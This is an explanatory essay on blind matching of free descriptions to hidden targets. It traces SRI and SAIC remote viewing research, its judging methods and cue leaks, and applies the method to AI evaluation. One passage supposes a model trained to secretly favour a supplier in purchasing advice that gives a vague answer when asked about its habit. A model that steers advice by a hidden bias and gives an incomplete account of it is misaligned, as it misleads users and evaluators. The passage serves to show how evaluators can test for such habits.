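# Blind matching of descriptions to hidden targets, from remote viewing to the evaluation of AI models

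## What blind matching measures and why open-ended outputs invite it

Blind matching is a method for scoring free descriptions of something the describer could not see. The describer talks, writes or draws, and then a judge who does not know the answer either decides which of several candidates the description fits best. If judges pick the right candidate more often than expected by chance, the descriptions probably contain some information about it. Parapsychologists have used the method for decades, especially in research on remote viewing, the supposed ability to describe a distant or hidden place without any ordinary way of knowing about it.

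### Remote viewing and its scientific standing

The physicists Harold Puthoff and Russell Targ began this research in 1972 at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI, now SRI International) in Menlo Park, California. *A Perceptual Channel for Information Transfer over Kilometer Distances* (1976) explains that they chose the name "remote viewing" because it was free of the associations of older terms such as clairvoyance and astral projection. In a typical trial, one person sat in a closed room at SRI with an experimenter while a small team drove to a place around San Francisco Bay. At an agreed time, the person described the place into a tape recorder and made sketches. The 1976 paper covers more than fifty experiments with nine subjects. NASA and three private foundations funded the work.

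The CIA ran its own remote viewing programme from 1972 to 1977, according to *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995), and the Defense Intelligence Agency became directly involved in about 1985, later under the name Star Gate. Targ had left SRI by then and had returned to laser research in 1982, as he recalls in *What Do We Know about Psi?* (Targ, 2019). He died in November 2026, aged 92, according to *Wegbereiter des „Remote Viewing“ Russel Targ verstorben* (Müller, 2026). Edwin May directed the SRI project from 1986. When it closed in 1989, government sponsorship moved to another contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), where it continued until the mid-1990s, again under May.

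The earlier of two official reviews of the evidence came from a committee of the National Research Council in 1988. Its chapter *Paranormal Phenomena* starts from a survey that had found 28 formal attempts to replicate remote viewing between 1973 and 1982, only 13 of them in refereed publications. The survey counted nine of those 13 as successes, seven of them from Puthoff and Targ themselves, but the committee found a serious flaw in each of the nine. A later, better-controlled experiment gave a marginal result. The committee called the case for remote viewing "not just very weak, but virtually nonexistent".

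By 1995 the SAIC experiments had added evidence gathered under tighter procedures, and the CIA commissioned the American Institutes for Research, a private research organisation, to assess the whole programme. The institute picked one reviewer known to be sympathetic, the statistician Jessica Utts, and one known to be sceptical, the psychologist Ray Hyman. In *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning* (Utts, 1996), Utts concluded that psychic functioning was well established by the standards of any other science. In *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena* (Hyman, 1995), Hyman accepted that the SAIC effects were too large and consistent to be flukes, and he admitted that he could not name the flaw that produced them. He still thought they fell well short of establishing psychic perception. The experiments came from one laboratory working in secret, nobody had repeated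 them independently, and as Hyman understood it, May had personally judged every free description in the series.

Mumford and colleagues took a position between Utts and Hyman on the statistics, and closer to Hyman on how to interpret them. They agreed that hits occurred more often than chance would predict. But the same viewers, judge and photographs were used throughout, so nobody could tell which of them was responsible. They also found that no remote viewing report had ever guided an intelligence operation.

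The dispute has changed little since. Tressoldi and Katz (2023), in *Remote Viewing*, pooled 36 studies and reported an average effect size of 0.34, which they call strong. Hyman's objection to earlier averages of this kind also applies here. Effects of similar size can have different causes, and pooling them does not reveal those causes. Escolà‐Gascón, Houran and colleagues (2023), in *Follow‐up on the U.S. Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) remote viewing experiments*, found no effect in 347 people who did not believe in psychic experiences and a significant one in 287 who did. But the non-believers worked from map coordinates and the believers from pictures, so the study cannot separate the effect of belief from that of target type. A related claim, that people can sense future events (precognition), has had a much larger test. The *Metascientific replication project with the advanced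 meta-experimental protocol* (2025) ran three studies with a total of 26,483 participants. The first did not find the predicted effect. The second found a tiny effect in the opposite direction, which did not appear in the third. Defenders of remote viewing can point to positive statistics, but they have no demonstration that scientists generally accept.

### Why a free description has no answer key

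Suppose we set all that aside and ask only whether a given description was right. In one SRI trial, the team visited a swimming pool complex. The subject, a former police commissioner named Pat Price, described a park-like area with two pools, a rectangular one of 60 by 89 feet and a circular one 120 feet across. The real pools were 75 by 100 feet and 110 feet across. But Price also thought the place was a water filtration plant, and he drew tanks that were not there.

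Puthoff and Targ treated Price's description as a typical case of correct elements with a mistaken function. When Targ retold the story more than forty years later, the errors were gone. He wrote that the site had indeed been a water purification plant and that water tanks had once stood exactly where Price drew them. The measurements had also changed. In this version Price puts the circular pool at about 80 feet, and Targ calls the dimensions correct. This can happen without bad faith, because a long description contains dozens of details, a real place has thousands of features and a history, and whoever scores the match decides which of them to compare.

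Almost any description resembles almost any place a little. The National Academies committee therefore refused to give scientific weight to striking resemblances, since nobody can work out how probable they were. The committee added that people who look for a match between a description and a place readily experience one, whether or not it is there.

Older experiments on extrasensory perception avoided the difficulty by leaving no room for description. In the 1930s J. B. Rhine at Duke University had people guess the order of cards that each bore one of five symbols. Each guess was either right or wrong, and luck alone would make one in five right. Parapsychologists call this a forced-choice test, and a test with open descriptions a free-response test. James Kennedy's *Free-Response Methods*, in the Psi Encyclopedia, says open descriptions are attractive because they allow a wider range of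 impressions and more engaging targets. However, one trial can take up to an hour, while a card guess takes seconds. Targ also disliked cards because a person who knows all the options has a vivid memory of each, and he believed those memories drowned out anything fainter.

Free-response experiments therefore produce richer answers but have no answer key. Utts explains a way around this. What a person says isn't random, so there is no way to define what a description would look like "by chance". Price might have liked talking about water, for example, and nobody can state the odds that he would mention a pool. But suppose an experimenter draws the target at random from a list of five places. If Price knows nothing about the draw, the probability that it picks the place that best fits his words is one in five, *whatever his words were*. The randomness comes from the choice of target, which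 the experimenter controls, so the describer can be as talkative, vague or eccentric as he likes.

### A toy case

In an example with three trials, the targets are a railway station, a public swimming pool and a chapel on a hill. The describer produces one description for each.

- Description A: long parallel lines, people standing about, a roof that is open at the sides.
- Description B: something flat and pale, echoes, a sharp clean smell.
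- Description C: high up, stone, quiet, one thing pointing at the sky.

Each of these descriptions, read alone, fits more than one place. The parallel lines and the people standing about could be the pool's lanes and the queue for its diving board. The flat, pale surface and the echo could belong to a station platform. An enthusiastic experimenter who took description A to the pool might well conclude that it fitted.

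A judge who does not know which trial went with which place now receives all three descriptions, unlabelled and in shuffled order, and pairs them with the places. The judge has to decide whether A fits the station *better than B and C do*, not whether it fits in some absolute sense. Of the six possible pairings, one gets everything right, three get exactly one pair right, and two get nothing right. (Getting exactly two right is impossible, because the third pair would then be right too.) A judge who pairs at random will therefore average one correct pair and get a perfect score one time in six. With only two places, a perfect score would come up half the time, as the National Academies committee pointed out, so a serious experiment needs many more than three trials.

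The toy case contains all the essential parts of blind matching. The *hidden target* is what a description is meant to be about. Here it is a place, but it can also be a picture, a fact or a concept. The describer has no ordinary means of knowing the target, and the judge does not know which candidate it is during scoring. The *transcript* is the free description from one trial, along with any drawings. A *decoy* is a wrong target that the judge sees beside the right one. For description A, the station is the hidden target, and the pool and the chapel are decoys. The right target and its decoys form the *matching set*. A *blind judge*, who may be a person or nowadays a computer model, matches transcripts to targets without knowing which belong together.

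In the toy case, as in the early SRI series, the target place from each trial serves as a decoy in the others. In the SAIC experiments, each trial had its own set of one target photograph and four decoys.

Blind matching tests whether descriptions distinguish their targets from one another. Suppose a describer says on every trial that there is a structure, some straight lines and a few people. An onlooker who was shown the right place each time would be mildly impressed, but a blind judge could only guess, because the transcripts are interchangeable. Early in the SRI work, Puthoff spent ten days travelling in Costa Rica while three subjects in California tried to describe where he was. They produced twelve descriptions for seven days. When he returned, Puthoff matched the descriptions to the days and got five of the twelve right. He and Targ put the probability of this happening by chance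 at 0.02. Puthoff was not an independent judge, since he had designed the experiment and been at every target. But a willingness to see likenesses everywhere would not have raised his score by itself, because he had to assign each description to a single day. To help him choose, a description had to contain something that fit one day better than the others, either a true detail about the place or an accidental clue about the date.

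The score therefore measures how well the transcripts allow a judge to tell the right target from the particular decoys used, not how accurate or complete the descriptions are. Utts notes that a near-perfect description earns the same first place as one with just enough information to beat the other four candidates. The score also cannot show how the information got into the transcript, which was all that Utts and Hyman still disagreed about.

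### The same problem with AI models

People who evaluate AI systems face a version of this problem. A language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, can word its answer to an open question in many ways. Sometimes the evaluator knows what the answer should be about but can't mention it in the question without spoiling the test.

Suppose an engineer trains a model to favour one supplier whenever it gives purchasing advice. To find out whether the model can report this habit, an evaluator asks it to describe how it makes recommendations. The model replies that it tends to value reliability and established relationships. Someone who knows the habit may read this as a partial admission, but it could also be a platitude. To check, the evaluator could train several models, each with a different habit, ask them all the same question, shuffle the replies and have a blind judge match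 replies to habits. The habit is the hidden target, the reply is the transcript, and the other habits are decoys. If the judge does no better than chance, the evaluator was reading the resemblance into the reply.

Blind matching here tests an ordinary route of influence, from a model's training to its output. *Testing Noetic Potential in Large Language Models* (Boyle, 2025) addresses a different question, whether chatbots have psychic powers. In a five-card guessing game, ChatGPT-4.1-mini scored 32 hits in 100 trials, where chance predicts 20. However, the model received feedback after every trial, and the website does not document its random generator.

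Evaluators often say that open-ended tasks have "no single correct answer", but the phrase covers two different situations. In the supplier example, many replies are acceptable. The model might name the supplier, describe the pattern in general terms or give a telling example. All these replies are about one fact, which the evaluator knows. The target is fixed even though the wording is open, just as it is when someone in a closed room tries to describe a swimming pool elsewhere.

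When someone asks a model for a poem about autumn, or for advice on whether to move to another city, there may be no hidden target to compare the output with. Judges can still give good reasons for preferring one output to another, and they can disagree about which is better, but they can't pick the right target from among decoys.

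## How SRI judges matched transcripts to places

By March 1974 the SRI team had finished nine trials with Pat Price, who had described the swimming pools. *Standard Remote-Viewing Protocol (Local Targets)* (Puthoff and Targ, 1978) gives the fullest instructions for such a series, covering every step from the list of places to the final score. It was written when other laboratories were already trying to repeat the work, and it sets out what Puthoff and Targ by then considered good practice. Their own early trials had not always followed it.

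### From the sealed envelope to the transcript

Someone who will have no further contact with the describer draws up a list of places, much longer than the number of planned trials. The places should be distinctive, such as bridges, towers, fountains and gardens, so that a judge could recognise one from a correct but sketchy description. The list should also include several places of each type, and the experimenters should tell the describer this. Otherwise a describer who had a bridge yesterday could rule out bridges today. This repetition can make judging harder, because if two fountains come up in one series, a transcript that mentions a fountain could belong to either.

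Each place goes on a card in a numbered envelope, and the shuffled envelopes go into a safe. Puthoff and Targ preferred to return a used target to the pool for methodological reasons. But they thought a describer who got an image of a place from an earlier trial might dismiss it as a memory, so they also allowed experimenters to replace a used target with a new one of the same type.

On the day, the describer and the experimenters meet in the laboratory before any of them knows the target. They agree on a starting time, perhaps 30 minutes ahead, long enough to reach the furthest place on the list. The delay is the same in every trial, so it gives the describer no hint of how far away the target is. One experimenter then draws a random number (SRI used a pocket calculator), takes the envelope with that number and opens it only after driving away.

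A second experimenter, who doesn't know the target either, stays behind to interview the describer. Puthoff and Targ argued in their 1976 paper that this left the interviewer free to ask questions, since someone who doesn't know the answer can't give it away. At the agreed time the interviewer asks for impressions of where the traveller is, usually for 15 minutes. If the describer says "I see Macy's", the interviewer asks what the place looks like instead, because Puthoff and Targ believed that raw impressions tended to be right and interpretations were almost always wrong. The interviewer also suggests new viewpoints, such as looking down on the scene from above, so that the describer doesn't spend the whole session on a flower, which might be accurate but wouldn't help a judge tell one place from another. The describer also makes sketches, which Puthoff and Targ considered more accurate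 than words.

When the traveller returns, everyone goes to the site so that the describer can see which images were right. But a describer who saw a fountain yesterday may mention it today, and a judge who reads the remark can infer that today's transcript probably belongs to a different place and came later in the series. An experimenter who takes no part in the judging must therefore delete all dates and references to earlier targets from the transcripts before judging begins.

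### Why the judge has to sort a whole series

Puthoff and Targ considered judging, in a sense, the most critical part of the procedure. A single perfect description might be a coincidence, and an imperfect one might be what they called a "grass is green, sky is blue" transcript, so general that it fits every target. They argued that only a blind judge who has to tell the targets in a series apart can rule out both explanations. Coincidental matches should not keep recurring across a series, and a judge can only guess which target goes with which transcript if every transcript fits every target.

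They offered two ways to match transcripts to places. Both start with equal numbers of transcripts and places, and the judge receives the transcripts in random order.

In *direct matching*, one judge visits all the places and pairs each transcript with a different place. An experimenter who holds the key then counts the correct pairs. As in the toy case, luck alone produces one correct pair on average, however many places there are. For five correct pairs out of nine, the paper's table gives a probability of about three in a thousand.

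In *rank ordering*, each place has its own judge, who visits only that place, reads all the transcripts and orders them from best to worst match. The experimenter adds up the ranks that the judges gave to the right transcripts. The total is the *sum of ranks*, and a low total means good matching. With five places it can run from 5, when every judge puts the right transcript first, to 25. Random ranking would give a total of 15 on average. In the paper's worked example the total is 9, and random ranking would produce a total that low or lower about four times in a hundred.

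Puthoff and Targ considered rank ordering harder to carry out than direct matching but more sensitive, because it gives partial credit. Suppose seven transcripts in a nine-trial series are easy to place, but the other two could each belong to either the marina or the nature reserve. In direct matching, a judge who swaps those two gets seven right, the same score as if the two transcripts had been worthless. In rank ordering, the same mistake puts the right transcript second at both places. The ranks then add up to 11, which is close to the perfect score of 9 and far below 45, the average for random rankings. They therefore called direct matching "overly conservative" and thought rank ordering better suited to results of middling quality.

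They did not say why each place needs its own judge, but the arrangement prevents one ranking from influencing the next. Someone who ranks the transcripts at every place remembers earlier choices, and may hesitate to put a transcript first at the toll plaza after putting it first at the marina. The rankings would then not be independent, although the probability table for sums of ranks assumes that they are.

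### The results for Price and Hammid

The SRI team ran nine trials with Price and then nine with Hella Hammid, a professional photographer whom they classed as a learner. For the main score in the 1976 paper, one judge visited each place and ranked all nine transcripts there. The paper describes this judge as an SRI research analyst with no other part in the research. The sum of ranks could range from 9 to 81.

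| Price's targets | Rank of right transcript | Hammid's targets | Rank of right transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover Tower | 1 | Methodist church | 1 |
| Nature reserve | 1 | Auditorium | 1 |
| Radio telescope | 1 | Merry-go-round | 1 |
| Marina | 1 | Parking garage | 2 |
| Bridge toll plaza | 6 | SRI courtyard | 1 |
| Drive-in theatre | 1 | Bicycle shed | 2 |
| Arts and crafts plaza | 1 | Railway trestle bridge | 2 |
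| Catholic church | 3 | Pumpkin patch | 1 |
| Swimming pool complex | 1 | Pedestrian overpass | 2 |
| **Sum of ranks** | **16** | **Sum of ranks** | **13** |

Puthoff and Targ calculated that the probability of getting a sum this low by chance was 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for Price (roughly 1 in 34,000) and 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ for Hammid (roughly 1 in 550,000).

Whether Price or Hammid did better depends on the scoring. Price had more direct hits, with seven first places to Hammid's five. But Hammid had the better sum of ranks, because none of Hammid's transcripts ranked below second, while one of Price's ranked sixth.

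The judge told the team that the best method was to compare every element of each transcript with every place, and to treat each comparison as an argument for or against a match. This was difficult because the judge didn't know which elements were correct, and many transcripts could fit several places. For example, a describer's impression of "looking out over a long distance" would suit a telescope on a hill, the observation deck of a tower or a jetty in the bay.

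As a check, five other SRI scientists visited the places and matched the transcripts to them. They got 7, 6, 5, 3 and 3 right for Price, and 5, 3, 3, 2 and 2 for Hammid. The judges' most common choice was correct for six of Price's nine places. The probability of getting six or more right by chance is 5.6 × 10⁻⁴.

Hammid also completed four trials in which she finished her description before the traveller had selected a place. Three judges each matched all four transcripts correctly. Each judge had a 1 in 24 probability of doing so by chance, since there are 24 ways to pair four transcripts with four places. Multiplying the three probabilities together would be wrong because the judges all read the same transcripts, so a single chance resemblance could have led all three to the same answer.

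In their 1976 paper, Puthoff and Targ also reported weaker results from two other learners, who did four trials each. The learners' combined score was not significant (p = 0.08).

### Where practice departed from the protocol

Harry and Arlene Snyder reviewed the research for a government sponsor in *Summary and Critical Evaluation of Research in Remote Viewing* (1979). They compared SRI's published accounts with one another and found many inconsistencies, several of which affect how much weight to give the Price and Hammid scores.

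The main scores came from a single judge who ranked the transcripts at every place. An earlier version of the written protocol, quoted by Snyder and Snyder, had called for this, so the separate judges of 1978 were a revision. Critics had objected that one person's rankings might not be independent. Puthoff, Targ and May (1979), in *Experimental Psi Research*, recalculated the probabilities with a method that doesn't require independence. The probabilities for Price and Hammid both rose, Price's to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵, but stayed well below the usual threshold of 0.05. On this point, the departure from the protocol made the results look somewhat stronger than they were, but it didn't account for their significance.

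The choice of procedure and judge is harder to defend. The team first published the Price series in October 1974, relying on the five scientists who matched transcripts to places. Those judges could use the same transcript more than once, contrary to the rule for direct matching. Ranking by a single judge appeared in 1975 with Hammid's series, and SRI explained it in a progress report as a more conventional and generally accepted evaluation. In the 1976 paper, the ranking became the main result for Price as well, with the five-judge matching as a "backup".

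Replying to a critic, Puthoff and Targ explained how they had chosen this judge. The best members of the two panels had made seven correct matches for Price and five for Hammid. A sixth judge then ranked both series and got the same scores. The team took this as a sign of reliability and used the sixth judge for the remaining series in the paper. Snyder and Snyder objected that choosing the judge this way maximised the results.

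The objection has force for the first two series. The panel averaged 4.8 correct matches for Price and 3 for Hammid, but the paper leads with a judge who did as well as the panel's best members. The objection has less force for the later series, because it is reasonable to pick a judge who has done well before. Even a skilled judge can only guess if the transcripts contain nothing useful. The changes in procedure also did not always help SRI. In a series with office and laboratory equipment as targets, a first report gave four correct matches out of twelve, with a probability of 0.015. For the 1976 paper, the team grouped the drawings by target, left out the spoken descriptions and had a judge rank the seven packets, and the probability rose to 0.036.

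The judge was also closer to the project than the phrase "not otherwise associated with the research" suggests. Targ later identified the judge of the Price series as Arthur Hastings, then a linguistics professor at Stanford. Snyder and Snyder describe Hastings as an SRI consultant whom Puthoff and Targ thanked for many discussions of their work. A judge who talks regularly with the experimenters might learn where they had been and when, which could raise a blind judge's score in a way that enthusiasm alone can't.

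Accounts of the target pool's size also differ. The 1976 paper gives more than 100 places. Snyder and Snyder found that an early progress report mentioned nine for the Price series and that the 1974 publication mentioned twelve, while Targ recalled 60. The size matters because Price visited each target after describing it. If the team didn't return used places to a small pool, he could safely avoid describing places he had already visited. His later transcripts would then fit the earlier targets badly, which would make matching easier for the judge even if Price knew nothing about the new target.

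Puthoff and colleagues answered that the pool contained several fountains, several churches and several boathouses, so knowing the last target gave no clue to the next. But most of their examples come from different people's series. Price's targets include one church and Hammid's include another, but no two of Price's nine places are of an obviously similar kind. According to the early progress report, the person who selected them had provided places "clearly differentiated from each other". Such places are easier for a judge to tell apart, but the 1978 protocol recommends the opposite to keep the describer uncertain.

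Others learned about the pool too. Snyder and Snyder point out that interviewers joined the visits after each trial, and that some describers, including Hammid, also travelled with the target team on other people's trials. An interviewer who didn't know that day's target could still have a fair idea of the sort of place SRI used.

Even at the right place, a judge had to decide where to stand and what to look at. For the pedestrian overpass, Hammid drew a set of nested squares and said this was the view from where the travellers were standing. Puthoff and Targ wrote that a judge at that spot would see something very similar. Snyder and Snyder asked whether anyone had directed the judge there. Puthoff and Targ said only that judges worked from a list of places and did not see the team's photographs, and the 1978 protocol gives no instructions on where to stand. Hammid's transcript ranked second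 for the overpass, so any help the judge had was not enough to put it first. But a judge who can choose among the many views at a large site has more chances to find one that fits.

The judges in the Price series also received unedited transcripts. Puthoff and Targ presented this as a safeguard, since an experimenter who edits a transcript could delete the mistakes and keep the hits. But the unedited transcripts also contained the kinds of remarks about dates and earlier targets that experimenters are supposed to remove under the 1978 protocol. Marks and Kammann (1978) made such cues central to their criticism in *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments*.

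## Leaks that let a judge match without reading the description

A *leak* is information that lets a judge or describer find the right answer by a route other than the one under test. SRI wanted to test whether information about a distant place could reach the describer and then, through the transcript, the judge. But if the transcript includes a date, and the judge knows which place the team visited on each date, the judge can match the transcript to the right place without reading the description.

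### Cues in the Price transcripts

Marks and Kammann, two psychologists working in New Zealand, began by repeating the SRI experiments. In *Remote Viewing Revisited* (1982), Marks recalled that visiting a target straight after a trial was compelling, and at times eerie, because so much of the description seemed to fit. But their blind judges failed to match the transcripts to the places, so Marks and Kammann tried to find out why SRI's judges had done so much better.

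They needed SRI's transcripts for this, but Puthoff and Targ repeatedly declined to release them. In 1979 Puthoff explained that analysts were still judging the transcripts blind and that an early release would spoil the work. That was a fair reason for a delay, since nobody can judge published material blind, but Marks was still waiting three years later. Arthur Hastings, who judged the Price series, lent Marks all nine Price transcripts and showed him six of Hammid's nine, but soon asked for them back because they had become confidential.

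Most of the text consisted of honest attempts to describe a place. In between, however, were dates, times and comments about other trials. One of the phrases that Marks and Kammann objected to was "second place of the day". In the marina transcript, Targ encourages Price with the words "Nothing like having 3 successes behind you", so the marina must have been the fourth target. (SRI had given a journalist what was supposed to be a complete copy of this transcript. It lacked two pages, including the one with Targ's remark.)

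A remark like Targ's reveals a transcript's position in the series but not the place, so it helps only a judge who also knows the order in which the places were used. According to Marks, SRI gave Hastings the list of Price's targets in exactly that order. A judge who noticed this could match the fourth transcript to the fourth place on the list without considering its description of boats. Puthoff denied in July 1978 that the judges had known the order, but in August 1980 he conceded that the judge had received the list in order of use, and called this an error.

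Marks tested how well judges could match using such cues alone, in a procedure he called *remote judging*. He gave people in New Zealand the list of Price's targets and only the stray remarks from the transcripts. None of them visited the targets, which were about 12,000 kilometres away. They matched the series exactly as accurately as Hastings had.

### Remote judging of the Hammid series

Puthoff and Targ maintained that Hastings, the judge of the Hammid series, had received her targets in random order. Hastings told Marks that he had received three lists, only one of which was random. Another was a stack of pages, one for each place, in close to the order in which the team had visited them (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order). Hastings was describing the stack as he had it in 1977, though, and the pages may have arrived in a different order. The third was a map of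 the nine places. Places the team had visited on the same half-day tended to have related codes on the map.

Four of the six Hammid transcripts that Marks saw carried dates. He counted 24 cues in the six transcripts and gave the cues to three remote judges, together with the lists and the map. The judges saw none of Hammid's descriptions. The table shows the rank each judge gave to the correct transcript.

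| Target | Remote judge A | Remote judge B | Remote judge C | SRI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methodist church | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Merry-go-round | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pumpkin patch | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Railway trestle bridge | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedestrian overpass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Parking garage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Sum of ranks** | **10** | **8** | **8** | **9** |

With six transcripts, a perfect total is 6 and random ranking would average 21. The comparison slightly understates the SRI judge's performance, because that judge had nine transcripts to rank at each place, and second among nine is a better result than second among six.

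Judge B explained that he paired transcripts 3 and 8 because both named Targ as the traveller and both came from September 18. In transcript 3, Hammid complained that Targ had said "I'll see you in church" as he left, so Judge B matched that transcript to the church and transcript 8 to the merry-go-round.

Puthoff was the traveller in the other four. Remarks about the time showed that transcripts 6 and 9 came from one morning, back to back, and that transcripts 2 and 7 formed another pair. On the map, the pumpkin patch and the railway bridge were very close together, while the overpass and the parking garage were further apart. Judge B assumed that each pair of transcripts matched one of these pairs of places. In the later pair, Hammid mentioned a "pumpkin field" that she had already seen, so the pumpkin patch and the bridge had to go with transcripts 6 and 9, and the overpass and the garage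 with 2 and 7. He wasn't sure of the order within each pair but chose one anyway.

The remark about church misled him. Transcript 3 belonged to the merry-go-round, so he ranked the right transcript second at both of Targ's places. He got the other four right.

Knowing the pairs was almost enough by itself to produce the SRI judge's score of 9. A judge who knows which two transcripts go with which two places could toss a coin to decide the order within each pair. The right transcript would rank first at both places or second at both, so each pair would add 2 or 4 to the total. Three pairs would add up to 9 on average.

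This doesn't prove that Hastings used the cues. He had visited the places and read the descriptions, and the remarks were scattered through pages of other text where he could have missed them. The remote judges also worked from extracts, and someone who knows the answers can leave out remarks that point the wrong way, although Marks did keep the misleading one about church. Because the remote judges never saw the descriptions, their scores can't establish Marks's conclusion that the descriptions were worthless. But a total of 9 would be unsurprising even if the descriptions were worthless, so it can't count as evidence for remote viewing.

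### Rejudging the Price series without the cues

If cues produced the original scores, judges should do no better than chance once the cues are removed. Marks and Kammann removed the cues from five of Price's transcripts and gave the transcripts to two research psychologists, who scored at chance. The test was so small that a judge with a modest ability to match the descriptions could easily have scored no better.

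In January 1979 SRI prepared a reply for *Nature*, which had published the criticism. Charles Tart, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, had run a new judging of the whole Price series. Tart (1979), in *Reanalysis of SRI Remote Viewing Experiments*, argued that a chance result may mean that the judge lacks the skill or motivation to find a faint signal among guesses and generalities. He therefore screened two candidates on five transcripts from a different SRI series, after removing any cues of the kind that Marks and Kammann had described. He chose the woman who matched all five, a result expected by chance once in 120 attempts, over the other candidate, who matched one.

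He then went through Price's nine transcripts and deleted anything that might reveal the order of the trials, along with every reference to another session. He shuffled the transcripts and the list of places separately. The judge, who didn't know the published results, toured all nine places before she read anything. She then returned to each one and rated every transcript against it from 0 to 100. (The drive-in theatre no longer existed, so she relied on its remaining driveways and her own memories of it.)

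The new judge gave the right transcript the highest rating at seven of the nine places. Hastings had also ranked the right transcript first at seven, and both judges missed the same two places, the bridge toll plaza and the Catholic church. At the church, the new judge gave 80 points to the toll plaza transcript and none to the right one. Most of her other ratings for wrong pairs were zero, and the odds Tart calculated from the full set of ratings were even longer than those for seven matches.

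Puthoff and Targ considered this a refutation, because a judge had matched the descriptions without the cues, which Marks and Kammann had claimed was impossible. Puthoff and Targ also complained that the critics had attacked the judging procedure and ignored the quality of the descriptions. A judge could match two of Price's descriptions without any dates. For the marina, he began by describing "a little boat jetty or boat dock along the bay", and for Hoover Tower, he said that the place seemed to *be* Hoover Tower.

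Screening the judge was reasonable, but Tart had edited both the screening material and the Price transcripts. Any kind of cue he overlooked could have remained in both, and a candidate who was good at noticing it would have passed the screening for the wrong reason. Tart also knew the published matches when he edited the transcripts, so he could have unintentionally favoured the hits. His result therefore depended heavily on the editing, which critics couldn't yet check.

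The transcripts became available in July 1985. In *Remote Viewing Exposed*, a 1986 letter to *Nature*, Marks and Christopher Scott reported that Tart's edited versions still contained cues. They called his failure to remove the cues "beyond comprehension".

That finding removes the guarantee that Tart's conclusion rested on, but it doesn't explain his result. Tart had also shuffled the list of places, so even if a leftover cue showed that a transcript came fourth, the judge wouldn't have known which place came fourth. To use the cue, she would have had to work out the order of the places from other evidence, as Judge B did. The obvious test would be to give new judges only the leftover cues and the shuffled list, and see whether they still matched seven. In 1988 the National Academies committee, which knew of the 1986 letter, described the dispute as unsettled. By then both sides accepted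 that the original transcripts had contained cues, but disagreed about whether the cues were enough to produce the matches.

Puthoff and Targ had also pointed to successes in other laboratories, but Marks found that information could have leaked in these too. Hastings and a colleague, David Hurt, had asked 36 people to describe one of six places. Hurt drove off with the target's name in a sealed envelope, leaving Hastings with the five envelopes that named the other places. Hastings then described all six places to the group, and 20 of the 36 chose the right one. If he had learned what was in the five envelopes, he could have worked out the target and unknowingly made it sound more inviting.

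In an experiment by Brenda Dunne and John Bisaha, two people described the same target independently, and some judges had to match their transcripts to each other. One pair carried the labels "Barb 5/9" and "Steve B 5/9", and the judges matched it correctly. In a later experiment by Marilyn Schlitz and Elmar Gruber, a person in Detroit described targets in Rome. The National Academies committee objected that Gruber, who had visited the targets, translated the descriptions into Italian for the judges. A translator who knows the answer may lean towards words that fit it.

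### What describers learn from earlier targets

The committee suspected that the dispute over dates had distracted everyone from a worse problem, which Hyman and Kennedy had independently raised in 1979. SRI's describers visited the target after each trial, which showed them what to avoid in their next description.

A judge may be able to match a whole series just because the describer avoids earlier targets. In the toy case, suppose the targets are the railway station, the pool and the chapel, in that order, and the describer visits each one after describing it. The describer has no psychic ability but doesn't want to repeat a place, so the second description contains nothing like a station, and the third contains nothing like a station or a pool.

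A judge then receives the three transcripts in shuffled order. One clashes with both the station and the pool, so it must belong to the chapel. Another clashes with the station, and since the chapel is taken, it must belong to the pool. The last one goes to the station, regardless of its content. All three matches are correct, although no description contains any information about its own target. The same reasoning works for any number of places, as long as the describer avoids every earlier target and the judge can tell which targets each description avoids.

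Real describers don't avoid earlier places perfectly, but even a partial tendency to do so would raise the score. An editor cannot remove this clue, because it comes from what the describer leaves out.

The National Academies committee rejected SRI's defence that its pool of places was large and varied. Every place has its own combination of features, since otherwise no judge could match a transcript to it. The committee is right that a varied pool can't close the leak. A describer who knows that fountains may recur is still unlikely to describe yesterday's fountain again. But variety should weaken the effect, and the committee had no measurement of how strong the effect was at SRI. It argued that perfect matching by this route was highly plausible, and that an experiment with such a leak can't demonstrate anything paranormal.

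In the Psi Encyclopedia, Kennedy describes the resulting stalemate. Proponents can say that such subtle cues are implausible and unproven, while sceptics can say the same about psychic perception and treat significant results from such experiments as evidence that the cues exist. As a recent example, he cites a 2025 study of a man who might have dreamed of future pictures. The man saw the target after each trial, and commented that some of his responses resembled earlier targets too closely and would be hard to judge. A participant with that worry has a motive to make the next response different from earlier targets.

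Experimenters can avoid the problem by keeping the targets secret from the describer, and from whoever sits with the describer, until the series is over. They can also let each describer do only one trial with a given set of targets, or use a new set of candidates for every trial, as SAIC did. If a set has to serve for several trials, they can draw the target from the full set each time, so that an earlier target remains a possible answer.

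### SAIC's Experiment One

Using new candidates for every trial makes it useless to avoid earlier targets, but it doesn't prevent every leak between trials. Utts had used a 1992 SAIC study, known as Experiment One, to show how well the programme guarded against known flaws, and Hyman had found no obvious flaw in the study. The psychologist Richard Wiseman wanted to repeat it and began by checking its procedure. He and his colleague Julie Milton report their findings in *Experiment One of the SAIC Remote Viewing Program*.

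Five describers each did 40 trials from home, half with a photograph as the target and half with a video clip. An experimenter in Pennsylvania kept the targets, looking at half of them during the trials and leaving the rest sealed. The describers faxed him their responses, and he posted the targets to them as feedback. Edwin May, in California, ranked the right target and four decoys against each response.

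The overall result was barely significant (p = 0.043). The effect came entirely from the photographs, as the video clips scored exactly at chance. Over 200 trials, random ranking would give a sum of ranks of about 600, and this result corresponds to about 566. A leak that moved the right target from third place to first in 17 of the 200 trials would produce that difference.

Two of the four possible leaks that Wiseman and Milton examined concerned handling. Someone who knows the answer and handles a response sheet may smudge or otherwise mark the parts that fit, and the judge may notice the marks without realising it. The published account seemed to allow this, both for the SAIC employee who prepared the responses and for the describers. According to May's final account, the employee didn't know the targets, and May judged from the faxes that describers had sent before they received any feedback.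 The man in Pennsylvania had handled those faxes and knew half the targets, but the trials in which he had seen the target scored no better than the others.

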